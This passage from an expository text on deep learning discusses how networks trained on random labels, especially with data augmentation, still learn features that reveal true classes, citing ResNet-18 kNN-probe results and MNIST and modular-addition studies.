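Completely random labels provide a stricter test, because they contain no information about the true classes. Anagnostidis, Bachmann and colleagues (2022), in *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization*, trained networks on such labels with and without strong augmentation (crops, flips, color changes and mixup). They then classified each test image by a vote among the correct labels of its 20 nearest training images in feature space. The table gives the accuracy of this probe on ResNet-18 in percent.

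| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6 | 16.6 | 4.6 |
| Random labels | 12.4 | 5.0 | 2.4 |
| Random labels, augmentation | 76.2 | 42.7 | 33.4 |
| Correct labels | 83.6 | 50.5 | 38.3 |
| Correct labels, augmentation | 91.3 | 68.2 | 46.6 |

The first row controls for what the probe learns from its correct labels. Without augmentation, training on random labels made the features much worse than those of an untrained network. With augmentation, it made them far better, even though the network fitted all the random labels of the unaltered images. When the researchers used the random labels for the vote, accuracy rose above chance only in the small MLP at the end of the network. This suggests that the earlier layers learned useful features and the last ones memorized the labels.

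The useful information came from the images. All altered versions of a photograph share its label, so a network can fit them more easily by giving them similar features, and features unaffected by cropping and color changes also help to recognize objects. Anagnostidis and colleagues tested this with 1,000 images, replacing the altered versions of each with 50 different photographs of the same true class. With correct labels, this raised the probe's accuracy from 69.7% with ordinary augmentation to 82.7%. With random labels, accuracy dropped from 54.7% to 12.4%, because different photographs don't share the details that make altered versions easy to group.

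Without augmentation, the evidence is mixed. On MNIST, Umar and colleagues also found that features learned from random labels gave lower test accuracy than features from an untrained network. But Ketha and Ramaswamy, using subspaces built from true labels, reached 95% accuracy in the last hidden layer of an MLP trained on fully random MNIST labels. They also report that trained networks beat untrained ones in at least one layer. Their MLP had four hidden layers to choose from, while Umar and colleagues' network had one.

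### Early features that survive and features that form later

Hidden true-class information may be a remnant of the early-learning phase. Ketha and Ramaswamy's training curves support this for most of their networks, since the probe's accuracy rose with the network's own and remained higher after the network's fell. In these runs, the features seem to survive with slight damage while the output changes. The damage could be greater than the probe's accuracy suggests, because the probe's averaging may hide some of it.

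In modular addition, the useful features apparently develop later, since accuracy on new pairs rose only after Liu and Lu's networks had fitted their training labels. It rose sooner when fewer labels were wrong. The rule must have kept improving, or gaining influence over the output, while the networks had the wrong labels memorized. Filtering the networks at many stages of training, rather than only at the end, would show which happened.

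Networks trained on random labels with data augmentation have no early-learning phase that could leave useful features behind. In Anagnostidis and colleagues' run, neither the training loss nor the probe's accuracy improved for 3,000 epochs, and then both improved rapidly, so the network formed its useful features while learning the random labels. Recovering the true class from a trained network's features therefore does not show that the network fitted correct labels first.
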